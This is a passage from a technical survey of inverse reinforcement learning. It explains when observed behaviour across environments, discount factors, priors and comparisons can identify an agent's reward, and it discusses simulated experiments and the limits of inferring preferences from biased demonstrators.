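| Action a in room 2 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 1 |
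| Action b in room 1 | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Action b in room 2 | −0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The top two rows add up to 0.1 in every column, and so do the bottom two, so one row is redundant. This is the only redundancy, so the rank is 3, as the condition requires for two states. The observer can therefore recover all four rewards up to a constant.

The S, X, Y example fails the same test because it has only four state-action pairs, which limits the rank to 4, and three states require a rank of 5. The experiment can't determine the bonus for being in S, but that bonus would matter only in an environment where the agent could stay there. The swap still settled how X compares with Y and the choice between a and b, so an experiment that fails the test can still be useful.

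Changing the discount factor can take the place of changing the dynamics. Rolland and colleagues prove that this determines the reward up to a constant when the actions' effects vary enough that only a constant function of the state has the same expected next value whatever the agent does. The two rooms meet this condition. The S, X, Y example again does not, but even there a second discount factor helps. For an agent with γ = 0.5, action a is worth p + x and action b is worth q + y, so the true gap is 1, while the rival reward still predicts 9. At α = 10, the real agent would take a about 52% of the time, compared with the 71% predicted by the rival reward. Combining p + x − q − y = 1 with the earlier equation p + 9x − q − 9y = 9 gives x − y = 1, without any swap. An impatient agent gives less weight to later rewards, so comparing it with a patient one separates immediate rewards from later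 ones.

The observer must know both discount factors for this, but seldom does. Tasks with a known deadline may be easier to find. Cao and colleagues show that a single environment can be enough if the task ends at a known time and the reward doesn't change during it, because an agent with one step left acts like one with a low discount factor. The agent must be able to reach every state at some common time, and different sequences of actions must divide its time among the states in sufficiently different ways. The observer also needs many runs, since the policy depends on how much time is left.

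### Recovering rewards in practice

Cao and colleagues tested this in a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions. The learner was given the dynamics and the exact policy of a demonstrator with γ = 0.95 and α = 1, and it searched for a reward from six random starting points. Its policies matched the demonstrator's probabilities to within about a ten-thousandth, but its rewards were wrong. When the learner also received the policy for γ = 0.25, it consistently recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller. The rewards improved even though the learner fit the two policies less closely, with differences on the order of a thousandth.

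Cao and colleagues did not check whether their environments were value-distinguishing. Rolland and colleagues checked the rank in 100 random problems with 18 states, and it was the required 35 every time. In a 100-cell grid, they recovered an action-dependent reward from two demonstrators whose moves went astray at different rates, with noise levels of 0.2 and 0.4. They also recovered the reward when only the discount factor differed.

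In Rolland and colleagues' windy grid, where the reward cannot be fully recovered, each demonstrator faced a different distribution of winds. Using more than four demonstrators brought no further improvement. With four, a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under a wind distribution that the learner had not seen, even though the reward was still wrong. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of demonstrators needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

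An investment model from economics gives the same result on a larger scale. A firm decides how much to invest, given its capital and a productivity level it can't influence. Each has 20 possible values, which makes 400 states. Observing the firm at two levels of volatility, 0.02 and 0.04, gave a rank of 552, but identifying the reward up to a constant requires 799. The reward could therefore still vary in 247 other independent ways. None of them affects the best policy at a volatility of 0.6, so the learner could still predict what the firm would do at that level.

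Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of sales, depreciated capital and investment. This determined the weights exactly. It also fixed the previously undetermined constant, because no combination of the three quantities is constant. But if the firm also cares about something else, the weights will be wrong, and observing the firm in two environments may not reveal the error.

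Rolland and colleagues show that the rank test remains reliable despite errors in the dynamics if the second-smallest singular value of the stacked table is larger than ε√(2A) times the larger discount factor, where A is the number of actions and ε bounds the error in each action's table. This singular value measures how close the table is to losing another rank. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.025. Cao and colleagues likewise warn that two environments can pass in theory and still give unstable estimates, which is the problem the principal angles were meant to measure.

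### Which environment to demonstrate in next

These results show whether a given pair of environments is enough, but an experimenter with many candidate environments and few demonstrations also has to choose which to try first. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studied this problem. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) credits it with showing that a learner can identify the reward if it chooses the tasks and sees the full policy in each one, and that the learner makes a bounded number of mistakes if an adversary chooses the tasks.

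Amin and Singh's greedy method reduces the volume of the feasible set. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead request the next demonstration in the environment where they expect the current reward estimate to do worst. In the S, X, Y example, a is the best action before the swap under every reward that fits a Boltzmann or MCE demonstrator, so another demonstration there is of little use. After the swap, a is best under some of those rewards and b under others, so an estimate can perform badly, and the demonstrator's choice shows which rewards are wrong. In their experiments, designed environments gave more transferable rewards than random ones, from fewer demonstrations. However, the method has no guarantees and requires a lot of computation. Choosing the fiftieth environment from 100 candidates takes on the order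 of 5,000 policy computations.

Villin and colleagues replace this search with a measure of how much information an environment gives about any possible change to the reward, such as a bonus for one action in one state. The measure is the curvature of the demonstrator's best soft return as the change grows. It is high if the demonstrator's behaviour would respond strongly to the change, and zero if the behaviour would not respond at all.

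In the S, X, Y example, changing from the true reward to the rival adds 9 to the reward for taking a and subtracts 1 for each step in X. Before the swap, these changes cancel, so the information is zero. After the swap, both change the gap between the actions in the same direction, by 18 in total. At α = 10, the information is then 0.71 × 0.29 × 18²/10, or about 6.7 per demonstration.

The learner adds up the information from all the demonstrations so far. For each candidate environment, it computes the ratio of new to accumulated information for every possible change, and the largest ratio is the candidate's information gain. An environment that says a lot about well-known parts of the reward therefore scores low. Villin and colleagues prove that, once the estimate is reasonably good, the regret in each candidate is at most its information gain times a factor that is the same for all candidates.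 The environment where the learned reward could do worst is then also the one most worth demonstrating in. (Their experiments use a variant that combines the ratios for all changes instead of taking the largest.)

The curvature depends on the true reward, which the learner doesn't know, so the method has two phases. It first rotates through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests the environment with the largest estimated gain and updates its estimate of the reward after each demonstration. After the first phase, the bound on worst-case regret shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of trajectories, regardless of the number of environments. For an environment outside the set, the bound has an extra term for the parts of the reward that no environment in the set can reveal, and more demonstrations don't reduce that term.

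### Four kinds of environment set

Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of ten environments with 20 states, 5 actions and deterministic moves. In equivalent sets, a reward learned in any environment works perfectly in all the others. In similar sets it works consistently well, and in uniformly diverse sets it transfers about equally badly between all pairs. Arbitrarily diverse sets mix environments that transfer well with some that hardly transfer at all. Each method received 100 trajectories of 100 steps. They then tested each method in 1,000 new environments with random dynamics. The table shows the worst regret across these new environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. Robust imitation trains a single policy to imitate demonstrators under several dynamics.

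| Method | Trained on a uniformly diverse set | Trained on an arbitrarily diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no rotation phase | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after rotation | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Environment design | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Rotation only | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Robust imitation | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Generative adversarial imitation in one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |

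In the uniformly diverse sets, nearly all the reduction in regret came from varying the environment. Rotation cut the regret of single-environment IRL by 83%, and actively choosing the environments cut the remaining regret by only another 9%. The active method chose each environment about equally often, so it differed little from rotation. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, rotation cut regret by only 20%, because it kept returning to environments that gave little new information. The active method concentrated on the environments that transfer well to the rest of the set and on the most isolated one, and cut regret by a further 36%.

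The rotation phase, which the proof requires, did not help. On the arbitrarily diverse training sets, regret rose steadily with the share of the budget used for rotation. Using a third of the budget this way raised regret by about 15%, and using all of it gave roughly three times the regret of choosing actively from the start.

The angles that Villin and colleagues used to build the sets predict these results poorly. The average second angle between pairs was about 33° in the arbitrarily diverse sets and about 2° in the uniformly diverse ones, where the target had been 45°. By that measure, the uniformly diverse sets should have been less informative, but the rewards learned from them transferred much better. An average over pairs is a poor measure of what ten environments determine together.

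### Why cloning did better than inference from one environment

Cloning beat single-environment IRL on both kinds of set, and on the arbitrarily diverse ones it nearly matched a rotation through all ten environments. Villin and colleagues don't explain this, but a possible reason involves the log-policy reward. Under the MCE model, that reward produces the demonstrator's policy whatever the dynamics, so cloning does what IRL would do if it always selected the log-policy reward. The comparison is therefore between two assumptions about the part of the reward that the data don't determine. The IRL method in this test effectively assumes that part is zero, because it starts from zero and never adjusts it.

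Neither guess is always better. In the S, X, Y example, one of the rewards that fit gives 18 for taking a and −1 for each step in X. After the swap, the real agent would take a only 29% of the time at α = 10, while a clone takes it 71% of the time and a policy trained on this reward takes it 94% of the time. Because IRL plans afresh in the new environment, a wrong reward can lead it further from the right policy than copying does. In the same example, though, the search from zero rewards described earlier led to the right choice. In Villin and colleagues' random environments, the log-policy reward was apparently the better guess, as one might expect of Lazzati and Metelli's average feasible reward.

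The same property explains the results on the equivalent sets, where all the methods performed about equally well on the training environments. In these sets, by definition, every reward that fits in one environment gives the right policy in the others. The log-policy reward fits and always gives the cloned policy, so the cloned policy must be right in all ten environments. Neither IRL nor a clever choice of environments can improve on it. Equal performance on these sets therefore does not show whether the learned rewards were correct.

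### What unsolvable mazes reveal

In the second test, the agent moved through 7-by-7 mazes with three goal squares, each with a random reward between 0 and 1 for waiting there. The learner could request demonstrations in any of 100 mazes, which ranged from nearly empty to heavily walled. In about a third of them, walls cut the agent off from every goal.

Without a rotation phase, active choice needed 20 trajectories to reach the worst-case regret that rotation reached with 100. With the rotation phase, it caught up after about 60. Villin and colleagues also tried choosing all the mazes in advance, using the information that a demonstrator with no preferences would provide. In the random environments, this had worked almost as well as choosing step by step (a regret of 13.5 versus 12.6 on unseen dynamics), but in the mazes it did worse than rotation.

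The active method often requested unsolvable mazes. When the goals are out of reach and there is enough open floor, an MCE demonstrator has no reason to prefer one square to another, so it chooses each action with equal probability. If a corridor square had a small reward, the agent would linger there. Random wandering therefore shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same, which rules out hidden rewards in many places at once. In a solvable maze, the agent heads for a goal and spends little time elsewhere, so its behavior reveals less about the other squares.

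How much an observer can learn from an unsolvable maze depends heavily on the behavioural model. An indifferent optimal agent might walk to the same corner every time, so Amin and Singh's observer could learn very little. A person in such a maze might test the walls or give up, and a learner that assumed the MCE model would read preferences into that behaviour.

### What the experimenter has to know and control

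All these methods need the dynamics of every environment. The experiments provide the exact dynamics and use tabular environments with at most 400 states. Villin and colleagues must compute a separate policy for each environment whenever they update the reward, which would take a lot of computation in a large task with many candidates. They suggest using a neural network's last hidden layer as a short list of features, but they have not tested this.

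The demonstrator must have the same reward and follow the assumed model in every environment. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee to a demonstrator that acts on a slightly different reward. A wrong α is one such case, because a noisier agent behaves exactly like one with smaller rewards. The regret then includes a term that more data can't remove. The bound on this term grows with the square of the mismatch, so it is 25 times as large for a 50% error as for a 10% error. But the extended guarantee only covers a demonstrator whose mistakes come from the same nearby reward in all the environments. It doesn't cover someone who finds one maze confusing and another easy, and the learner may mistake that difference for evidence about the reward.

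The environment must also be easy to change. Villin and colleagues have in mind a robotics laboratory that can alter an object's weight or friction in minutes but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. If the environment is hard to change, the learner can request several trajectories per environment, up to a limit, without weakening the guarantee. Economists cannot change the environment at will, so Rolland and colleagues suggest waiting for it to change by itself. The agent's behaviour then counts as a demonstration only after the agent has fully adapted. A firm still adjusting to a new tax acts as if it were in the old environment, so an observer who assumes the new one will infer the wrong reward from correct data.

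## Simulated tests of inferred preferences

An observer who can't change the environment may still want to know what the agent prefers and by how much. This requires more informative data than imitation does, because an imitator only needs to know which action the agent takes in each state. To infer preferences, the observer has to estimate how strongly the agent prefers one policy to another, even though the agent may never have followed either.

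Suppose that all rewards in the S, X, Y example lie between 0 and 1, and that an optimal demonstrator takes action a. An imitator can act optimally by copying this choice, but always taking a could be better than always taking b by any amount from 0 to 10.

### A road with three lanes

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the problem with a small simulation in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems* (ICLR 2026). A simulated agent, Alice, cares about the items on a road with three lanes. Each position holds a ball, a square, a triangle or nothing, so there are 12 combinations of lane and item. Alice's reward is 0.7 for a ball, 0.1 for a square, 0.2 for a triangle and 0 for an empty position. The learner knows that only the items matter and that each is worth between 0 and 1, which leaves three unknown values.

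The learner has to estimate how much Alice prefers a policy that always steers right over one that always steers left. A trip starts in the centre lane and lasts five steps. Steering right succeeds 70% of the time and steering left 60%; otherwise the car stays in its lane. Under Alice's true reward, always steering right has an expected return 0.39 higher than always steering left.

The learner receives six pieces of feedback: one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of single trajectories. In a policy comparison, Alice judges the general behaviour of two other drivers. The demonstration and the policy comparisons come from roads with different layouts. Some of the feedback is imprecise. For example, the learner can infer from the demonstration only that its policy's return is within 1 of the best possible, which is a wide margin because even five balls in a row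 would earn Alice only 3.5.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, searches the feasible set for the rewards that give the smallest and largest difference in return between the two policies. These differences were −0.62 and 1.02, so the six pieces of feedback don't even determine which policy Alice prefers.

If the learner states a difference of x, its error could be as large as x + 0.62 or 1.02 − x, whichever is larger. The two are equal at the midpoint:

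x = (1.02 − 0.62)/2 = 0.20, with a worst-case error of (1.02 + 0.62)/2 = 0.82.

Any other answer makes one of the two errors larger. Even the true answer, 0.39, has a worse guarantee of 1.01, because the learner has to allow for −0.62. A learner that picks an arbitrary feasible reward could land at one end of the range while the truth lies at the other, an error of 1.64. (With Alice's actual reward, the error could not exceed 1.01.)

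The midpoint missed the true value by only 0.19, but this is one illustrative run with one random set of feedback. It shows that ambiguity can hide the direction of a preference, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. The learner already had the exact policies and dynamics, so recording more trips by the same drivers would not narrow the range.

New kinds of feedback would narrow the range, but a narrower range doesn't always have a more accurate midpoint. In the S, X, Y example with a Boltzmann demonstrator and rewards between 0 and 18, the value of X over Y lies between −10 and 30, and the midpoint, 10, happens to be correct. If the agent then truthfully says that it prefers X to Y, the range shrinks to 0 to 30 and the worst-case error falls from 20 to 15. But the midpoint moves to 15, which is wrong by 5.

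### Weighting the rewards that fit

The midpoint depends only on the two most extreme rewards. A Bayesian learner uses all of them and weights them by probability. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), start with a prior, which is a probability distribution over rewards before the learner sees any behaviour. They multiply it by a likelihood, which measures how well a reward R explains the observed actions. The result, after rescaling, is the posterior:

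P(R | data) ∝ exp(β × the sum of Q\*(s, a) over the observed actions) × P(R).

This likelihood lacks the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which also depends on the reward. Adding 1 to every reward raises every Q\* by 1/(1 − γ), which makes the reward look more probable even though behaviour doesn't change. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) call this likelihood ad hoc and probably the weakest point of the approach, and they use the full Boltzmann formula instead.

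The table applies the full formula to the S, X, Y example, with unlimited data from a Boltzmann demonstrator and known β. The prior is uniform between 0 and the maximum reward. The true value of X over Y is 10.

| Inferred value of X over Y | Maximum reward 1 | Maximum reward 9 | Maximum reward 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 9.4 | 10 | 10 |
| Worst-case error of the midpoint | 0.56 | 10 | 20 |
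| Posterior mean | 9.4 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.25 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| Posterior probability that the agent prefers Y | 0 | 0 | 13% |

The behaviour is the same in all three columns. The posterior looks more informative than the worst case because an extreme preference requires several extreme rewards at once, and a uniform prior makes such combinations rare, although the demonstrations give no evidence that they are.

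### Agents that fall short of their own preferences

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis treat IRL as a case of preference elicitation, the problem of finding out which events a decision maker prefers and by how much. Their demonstrators choose noisily, to a degree set by an unknown parameter β. The learner therefore needs a prior on β as well as on the reward, and it samples both together.

The experiments used random decision processes and random mazes, with 100 runs per setting. The score was the learned policy's regret, summed over all starting states. Policies trained on the inferred rewards consistently beat the demonstrator, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. A second version of the method, which also estimated the rewards the agent had received, beat the demonstrator less reliably. Ng and Russell's linear program, Ramachandran and Amir's method and a game-theoretic method did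 not improve on the demonstrator on average.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis conclude that a learner can determine preferences accurately from suboptimal behaviour. Their score supports a weaker claim because it measures policies in the demonstrator's own environment, where ambiguity does the least harm. With enough data, a learner could outperform a Boltzmann demonstrator without inferring any reward, by always taking the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state. However, the experiment shows that their method needs less data than competing methods to find good actions.

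The policy score reveals little about the strength of preferences, which depends on β. The demonstrators' β ranged from about 1 to 21, but the prior was exponential with a mean of 1. The main sampler drew its candidates from this prior, and 10,000 draws have only about a one in three chance of including any value above 10. For the most consistent demonstrators, the sampler could hardly have found the right β, so it probably attributed some of their consistency to stronger preferences. The policy score can't detect this error, because rescaling a reward doesn't change which actions are best.

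The prior may also have helped in the comparison with other methods, because the true rewards came from the same family of distributions that the learner assumed. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis suspect that Ramachandran and Amir's method did badly because its prior was very restrictive, but they did not test this by changing the prior.

### How much of the accuracy comes from the prior

Ramachandran and Amir report some evidence that a wrong prior does not always ruin reward estimates. In their main test, the true rewards came from normal distributions while the learner assumed a uniform prior. The learner's estimates were still much better than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, in distance from the true reward and in policy loss.

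They also tested different priors in simulated adventure games where an agent searches a dungeon for treasure. Two states are neighbours if they differ in a single fact, such as whether a door is locked. An Ising prior, borrowed from physics, links the rewards of neighbouring states. It produced significantly more accurate rewards than a uniform or a Gaussian prior, so knowledge about the task can supply information missing from the demonstrations.

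In a more revealing test, Choi and Kim's *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011) divided gridworlds into regions and drew each region's reward weight from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The learner received ten 50-step trajectories and returned the maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward, the most probable one, under either a uniform prior or the true Gaussian. Reward error is the L2 distance from the true weights, and policy loss is the learned policy's regret. The last column is calculated from the number of weights, assuming they had a standard deviation of 0.1.

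| Grid and number of weights | Reward error, uniform prior | Reward error, true prior | Policy loss, uniform prior | Policy loss, true prior | Reward error of answering zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24, 36 weights | 4.45 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.6 |
| 24 × 24, 144 weights | 8.46 | 1.30 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 24 × 24, 576 weights | 13.87 | 2.40 | 1.06 | 0.40 | 2.4 |
| 32 × 32, 64 weights | 5.68 | 0.94 | 1.63 | 0.41 | 0.8 |
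| 32 × 32, 256 weights | 10.50 | 1.62 | 1.34 | 0.77 | 1.6 |
| 32 × 32, 1,024 weights | 18.21 | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.87 | 3.2 |

The true prior cuts the reward error by more than 80% in every row. Its effect on policy loss is less consistent, and the loss rises slightly in the first row. The prior affects the inferred reward much more than the policy, as one would expect if most of the reward error comes from ambiguity that does not harm imitation.

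The last column suggests that, with the true prior, the learner's reward error is almost the same as that of a learner that ignores the demonstrations and answers zero everywhere. This comparison assumes that the weights have a standard deviation of 0.1. Choi and Kim instead give 0.1 as the variance, which would make the error from answering zero about three times as large as the table shows. But then 500 observed moves would have explained about 90% of the variation in 1,024 weights, which is hard to believe. The close match in the larger problems makes a standard deviation of 0.1 more likely. If so, nearly all the apparent accuracy of the rewards came from the prior.

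The demonstrations still mattered for the policies. Maximum margin planning, another method in the comparison, had almost the same reward errors as the MAP learner with the true prior, but its policy losses were between 8.9 and 16.3.

Choi and Kim's second experiment, a car race, has only five weights, so the inferred preferences are easy to interpret. One simulated driver's true weights were 1 for reaching the goal, 0.1 for high speed and 0 for everything else. The MAP learner estimated 0.29 for high speed and −0.19 for leaving the track, wrongly inferring that the driver disliked leaving it. The posterior mean had nearly the same errors. These estimates varied by only about 0.02 across ten sets of demonstrations, so their consistency did not show that they were accurate.

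### Assuming that the reward is simple

Another way to choose among the rewards that fit is to prefer simple ones. In the S, X, Y example with a Boltzmann demonstrator, the rewards with the smallest total size give nothing for actions and make X worth 10 more than Y. This is correct because the true reward is simple in the same way. If an agent's true reward were the rival, the same rule would get the difference between X and Y wrong by 10.

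In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) apply this idea to rewards that change over time. For example, an agent may explore, then get thirsty and look for water, then head home. If the reward can change at every step, the ambiguity arises at each one. Their sparsity prior favours the reward with the fewest changes. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task and keeps one reward for as long as it can explain the behaviour, then starts another. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes. Their rank prior favours rewards that combine as few features as possible, and the features don't have to be specified in advance.

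One experiment tested the sparsity prior in a 5-by-5 gridworld over 50 steps, with five random changes of reward. The score measures how closely the inferred division of the steps into periods matches the true one. A perfect match scores 1, and random guesses score 0 on average.

| Data from the MCE demonstrator | Score | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 8 million trajectories | 1.00 | 5.0 |
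| 4 million trajectories | 0.97 | 4.8 |
| 1 million trajectories | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| 200,000 trajectories | 0.39 | 1.1 |

With less data, the method finds too few changes, because a simpler reward then fits within the margin of error. Shehab and colleagues regard this as a sensible simplification under uncertainty. But an observer would wrongly conclude that the agent's preferences were stable. The method also needs a very large amount of data for only 25 cells, partly because it must estimate a separate policy for each of the 50 steps.

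For the rank prior, the true reward combined two features, one for being at home and one for being at the water. The method recovered both when given the exact policy. Shehab and colleagues then trained policies on the learned reward in two altered grids, one with extra barriers and one with cells that tended to trap the agent. They scored each policy by the average log-likelihood of the true agent's behaviour, where higher is better. In the grid with barriers, the learned reward scored −1.252, close to the true reward's −1.250. Copying the old policy scored −1.285, and two earlier IRL methods scored −1.324 and −1.355. In the other grid, the learned reward's score was again the closest to the true reward's.

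These results show that assuming the reward is simple can remove a lot of harmful ambiguity when that assumption is correct. In both experiments, the true reward had the structure that the prior favoured, so neither shows what happens when the agent's preferences drift a little at every step or depend on many features.

### Adding comparisons to demonstrations

A demonstration contains many choices but may reveal little about the preference in question, which a comparison can address directly. After an agent that makes Boltzmann errors with β = 1 compares a step in X with a step in Y 1,000 times, the learner can estimate the difference in reward with a standard error of about 0.07, and therefore the value of X over Y to within about 0.7. No number of demonstrations before the swap could achieve this. However, each answer supplies at most one bit of information, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues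 (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*.

They therefore combine the two in a method called DemPref. Demonstrations first give a rough probability distribution over reward weights. The learner then chooses the comparisons that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. Bıyık and colleagues prove that starting with demonstrations is the most informative order, because the learner can adapt only its questions, and can fit them to what the demonstrations left uncertain. In simulations, the combination learned rewards more efficiently than either source alone. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan and colleagues (2019) had already found an earlier version significantly more efficient than a standard method that used only comparisons.

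The judge has to be able to answer the questions. If a car's preferred merging speed could be anywhere from 20 to 30 mph, an accurate choice between 24.9 and 25.1 would halve the range. But a person can't tell these speeds apart, so their answer would be nearly random. Bıyık and colleagues choose questions by the information they expect from a fallible judge, which rules out questions like this.

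The formula for DemPref's starting distribution again leaves out the denominator that accounts for the other available trajectories. As a result, if every possible route passes ten traffic lights, demonstrating any route counts as evidence that the driver likes traffic lights. Later comparisons can correct this, but only if they test the supposed preference for traffic lights.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) extends the combination to four sources: demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops. Each source has its own likelihood, and multiplying these likelihoods gives a single posterior over rewards. This avoids training a separate reward model for each source and then reconciling their scales. In simulated benchmarks, learning from all four sources together did better than learning from any one, and the resulting policies were more robust to changes in the environment.

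Baur and colleagues also propose using the posterior's uncertainty to judge how far to trust the inferred reward. This is risky when the reward is ambiguous, because their method gives each state-action pair's reward its own normal distribution and ignores correlations between pairs. In the S, X, Y example, demonstrations determine the combination p + 9x − q − 9y but not the four individual rewards, so the uncertainty lies almost entirely in the correlations. As the data grow, the best approximation with independent normal distributions has variances that shrink towards zero for all four rewards, even though the demonstrations never determine them.

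### Reporting a range, a distribution or a single reward

A single reward is the easiest result to compute and use, so Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2014) chose the MAP estimate over full Bayesian inference in a study that aimed to improve on the demonstrator's policy in the same task. Choi and Kim argue that the MAP estimate is also better than the posterior mean. In their example, a chain of five states has a small reward at the left end and a large one at the right. An optimal agent keeps trying to move right, but the best policy for the posterior mean goes back to the left end from one or two of the states. The MAP reward leads to the optimal policy in every state.

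The mean fails because the noisy likelihood leaves some probability on rewards that contradict the demonstrations, and these pull the average away. This is consistent with Ramachandran and Amir's proof that the best policy for the mean reward has the lowest expected loss, because the proof averages over all the rewards in the posterior, while the chain example uses one true reward. In the gridworlds, the MAP estimate with the uniform prior had a larger reward error than the posterior mean in all four problems where Choi and Kim tried both, although they describe MAP as consistently better.

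The MAP estimate is also a problem for statements about preferences because, with a flat prior and unlimited data, it depends on where the search starts, just as the result of a maximum entropy method does.

A posterior lets an observer estimate how probable it is that an agent prefers X. This estimate is useful if there are good grounds for the prior, such as earlier studies of similar agents. Otherwise it can reflect little more than the limits someone chose for the rewards, as in the S, X, Y table. Repeating the analysis with several plausible priors is an easy check. If the inferred preference changes direction between them, the analysis has not shown what the agent prefers.

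Lazzati and Metelli's worst case also depends on the limits. It needs no weights on the rewards within them, but it leads to caution. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis suggest that such caution explains why the game-theoretic method in their test, which also guards against the worst case, never outperformed the demonstrator. One unlikely reward at the edge of the feasible set can greatly widen the range, and one mistaken comparison can exclude the true reward if the learner treats the comparison as certain.

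The two ends of the range are more useful than the midpoint for judging what an agent wants. If both ends are positive, the inferred preference is positive under any prior within the same limits. Reporting only the midpoint of 0.20 for Alice would suggest a mild preference for steering right, although the feedback is also compatible with a stronger preference for steering left.

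## Simulated demonstrators who do not fit the assumed model

The commuter may take the coast road because they wrongly believe it is faster, not because they prefer it. The experiments so far excluded this possibility, because the learner either had the correct model of how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour or lacked only the demonstrator's noise level.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A learner that allows only for random slips can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A learner that assumes the student overvalues short-term rewards might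 infer that the student loves writing through the night.

### Fitting a planner to any reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the link from reward to behaviour a planner. It is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, so it contains all of a person's skills and biases. A planner and a reward fit a person if the planner turns that reward into the person's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the environment and the complete policy, so further observation can't help. Their argument has five steps:

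1. Every reward fits. For any reward there is a planner that returns the observed policy, for instance one that ignores the reward.
2. No fitting pair is much simpler than the policy. Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A short program can turn any fitting pair into the policy by running the planner on the reward, so a very simple pair would also provide a very short program for the policy.
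3. Some absurd pairs are almost as simple as the policy. The table below lists three.
4. Reversing both parts of a pair adds almost nothing to its complexity. If a planner and a reward R fit, then so does the reward −R with a planner that flips the sign of its input first.
5. A realistic pair is considerably more complex than the policy.

| Planner | Reward | The agent that takes a in the S, X, Y example |
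|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and returns the observed policy | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the observed action in each state, 0 for others | Wants to take a and always succeeds |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the observed action in each state, 0 for others | Wants to avoid a and always fails |

The agent that always succeeds is fully rational, because its greedy choices also maximize return. Its reward is the policy in another form, like the log-policy reward. All three pairs make X and Y equally good.

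Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner that prefers simple explanations would favour absurd pairs over the realistic one. This depends on step 5, a conjecture for which they give informal evidence. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include the size of every such effect. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, between people, and even with the order of the questions, so choosing one of them adds information that the policy doesn't contain.

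The reversed-reward problem doesn't depend on step 5. Even if the realistic pair were the simplest, its negative would be about equally simple, so a preference for simplicity can't determine whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it.

### Replies to the argument

Simplicity depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic pair takes a single character to write. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to languages in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't help, because a planner that ignores its reward runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but it would still admit mixtures of them, such as a person who is indifferent in half of the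 states and greedy in the rest.

Observing the agent in several environments resolved much of the ambiguity when the planner was known, but it helps less when the planner is unknown. After the swap in the S, X, Y example, the agent takes b. A greedy planner can't explain both choices with the same state-action reward, so the second environment rules out that planner-reward pair. But more environments can't rule out a planner that ignores its reward, because it can return a different policy in each one. They also can't distinguish an agent that always minimises −R from one that maximises R, because the two behave identically.

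An observer could also look at how the agent makes its decisions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that he will probably win. If Alice were a program, an observer who knew what the variables in her code stood for could see which estimate she used and how she used it. Nobody knows how to read a brain in this way.

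The remaining reply is to accept the conclusion and add assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from people's frequent agreement about what others want that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Even the weak assumption that people usually come closer to the best possible return than to the worst rules out the pair that always fails, but it doesn't settle how much of a particular choice is due to bias.

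### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. They also assume either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the learner knows its reward in some tasks. They then test whether a neural network can learn the demonstrator's planner from data.

The tasks were random gridworlds of 14 by 14 cells, with non-zero rewards in seven cells. Six simulated demonstrators planned without noise. One was optimal and one was myopic, with a short planning horizon. Two were hyperbolic discounters, who overvalue near rewards. The naive one doesn't foresee that a small reward on the way will tempt it, and the sophisticated one takes a detour to avoid the temptation. The last two, one overconfident and one underconfident, misjudged the probability of the most likely next state. Six more were Boltzmann-noisy versions of the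 first six.

Each method received 8,000 policies. The score is the true return of the best policy for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over ten runs. The last column gives scores with the network replaced by a nearly exact planner that assumes no bias and little noise.

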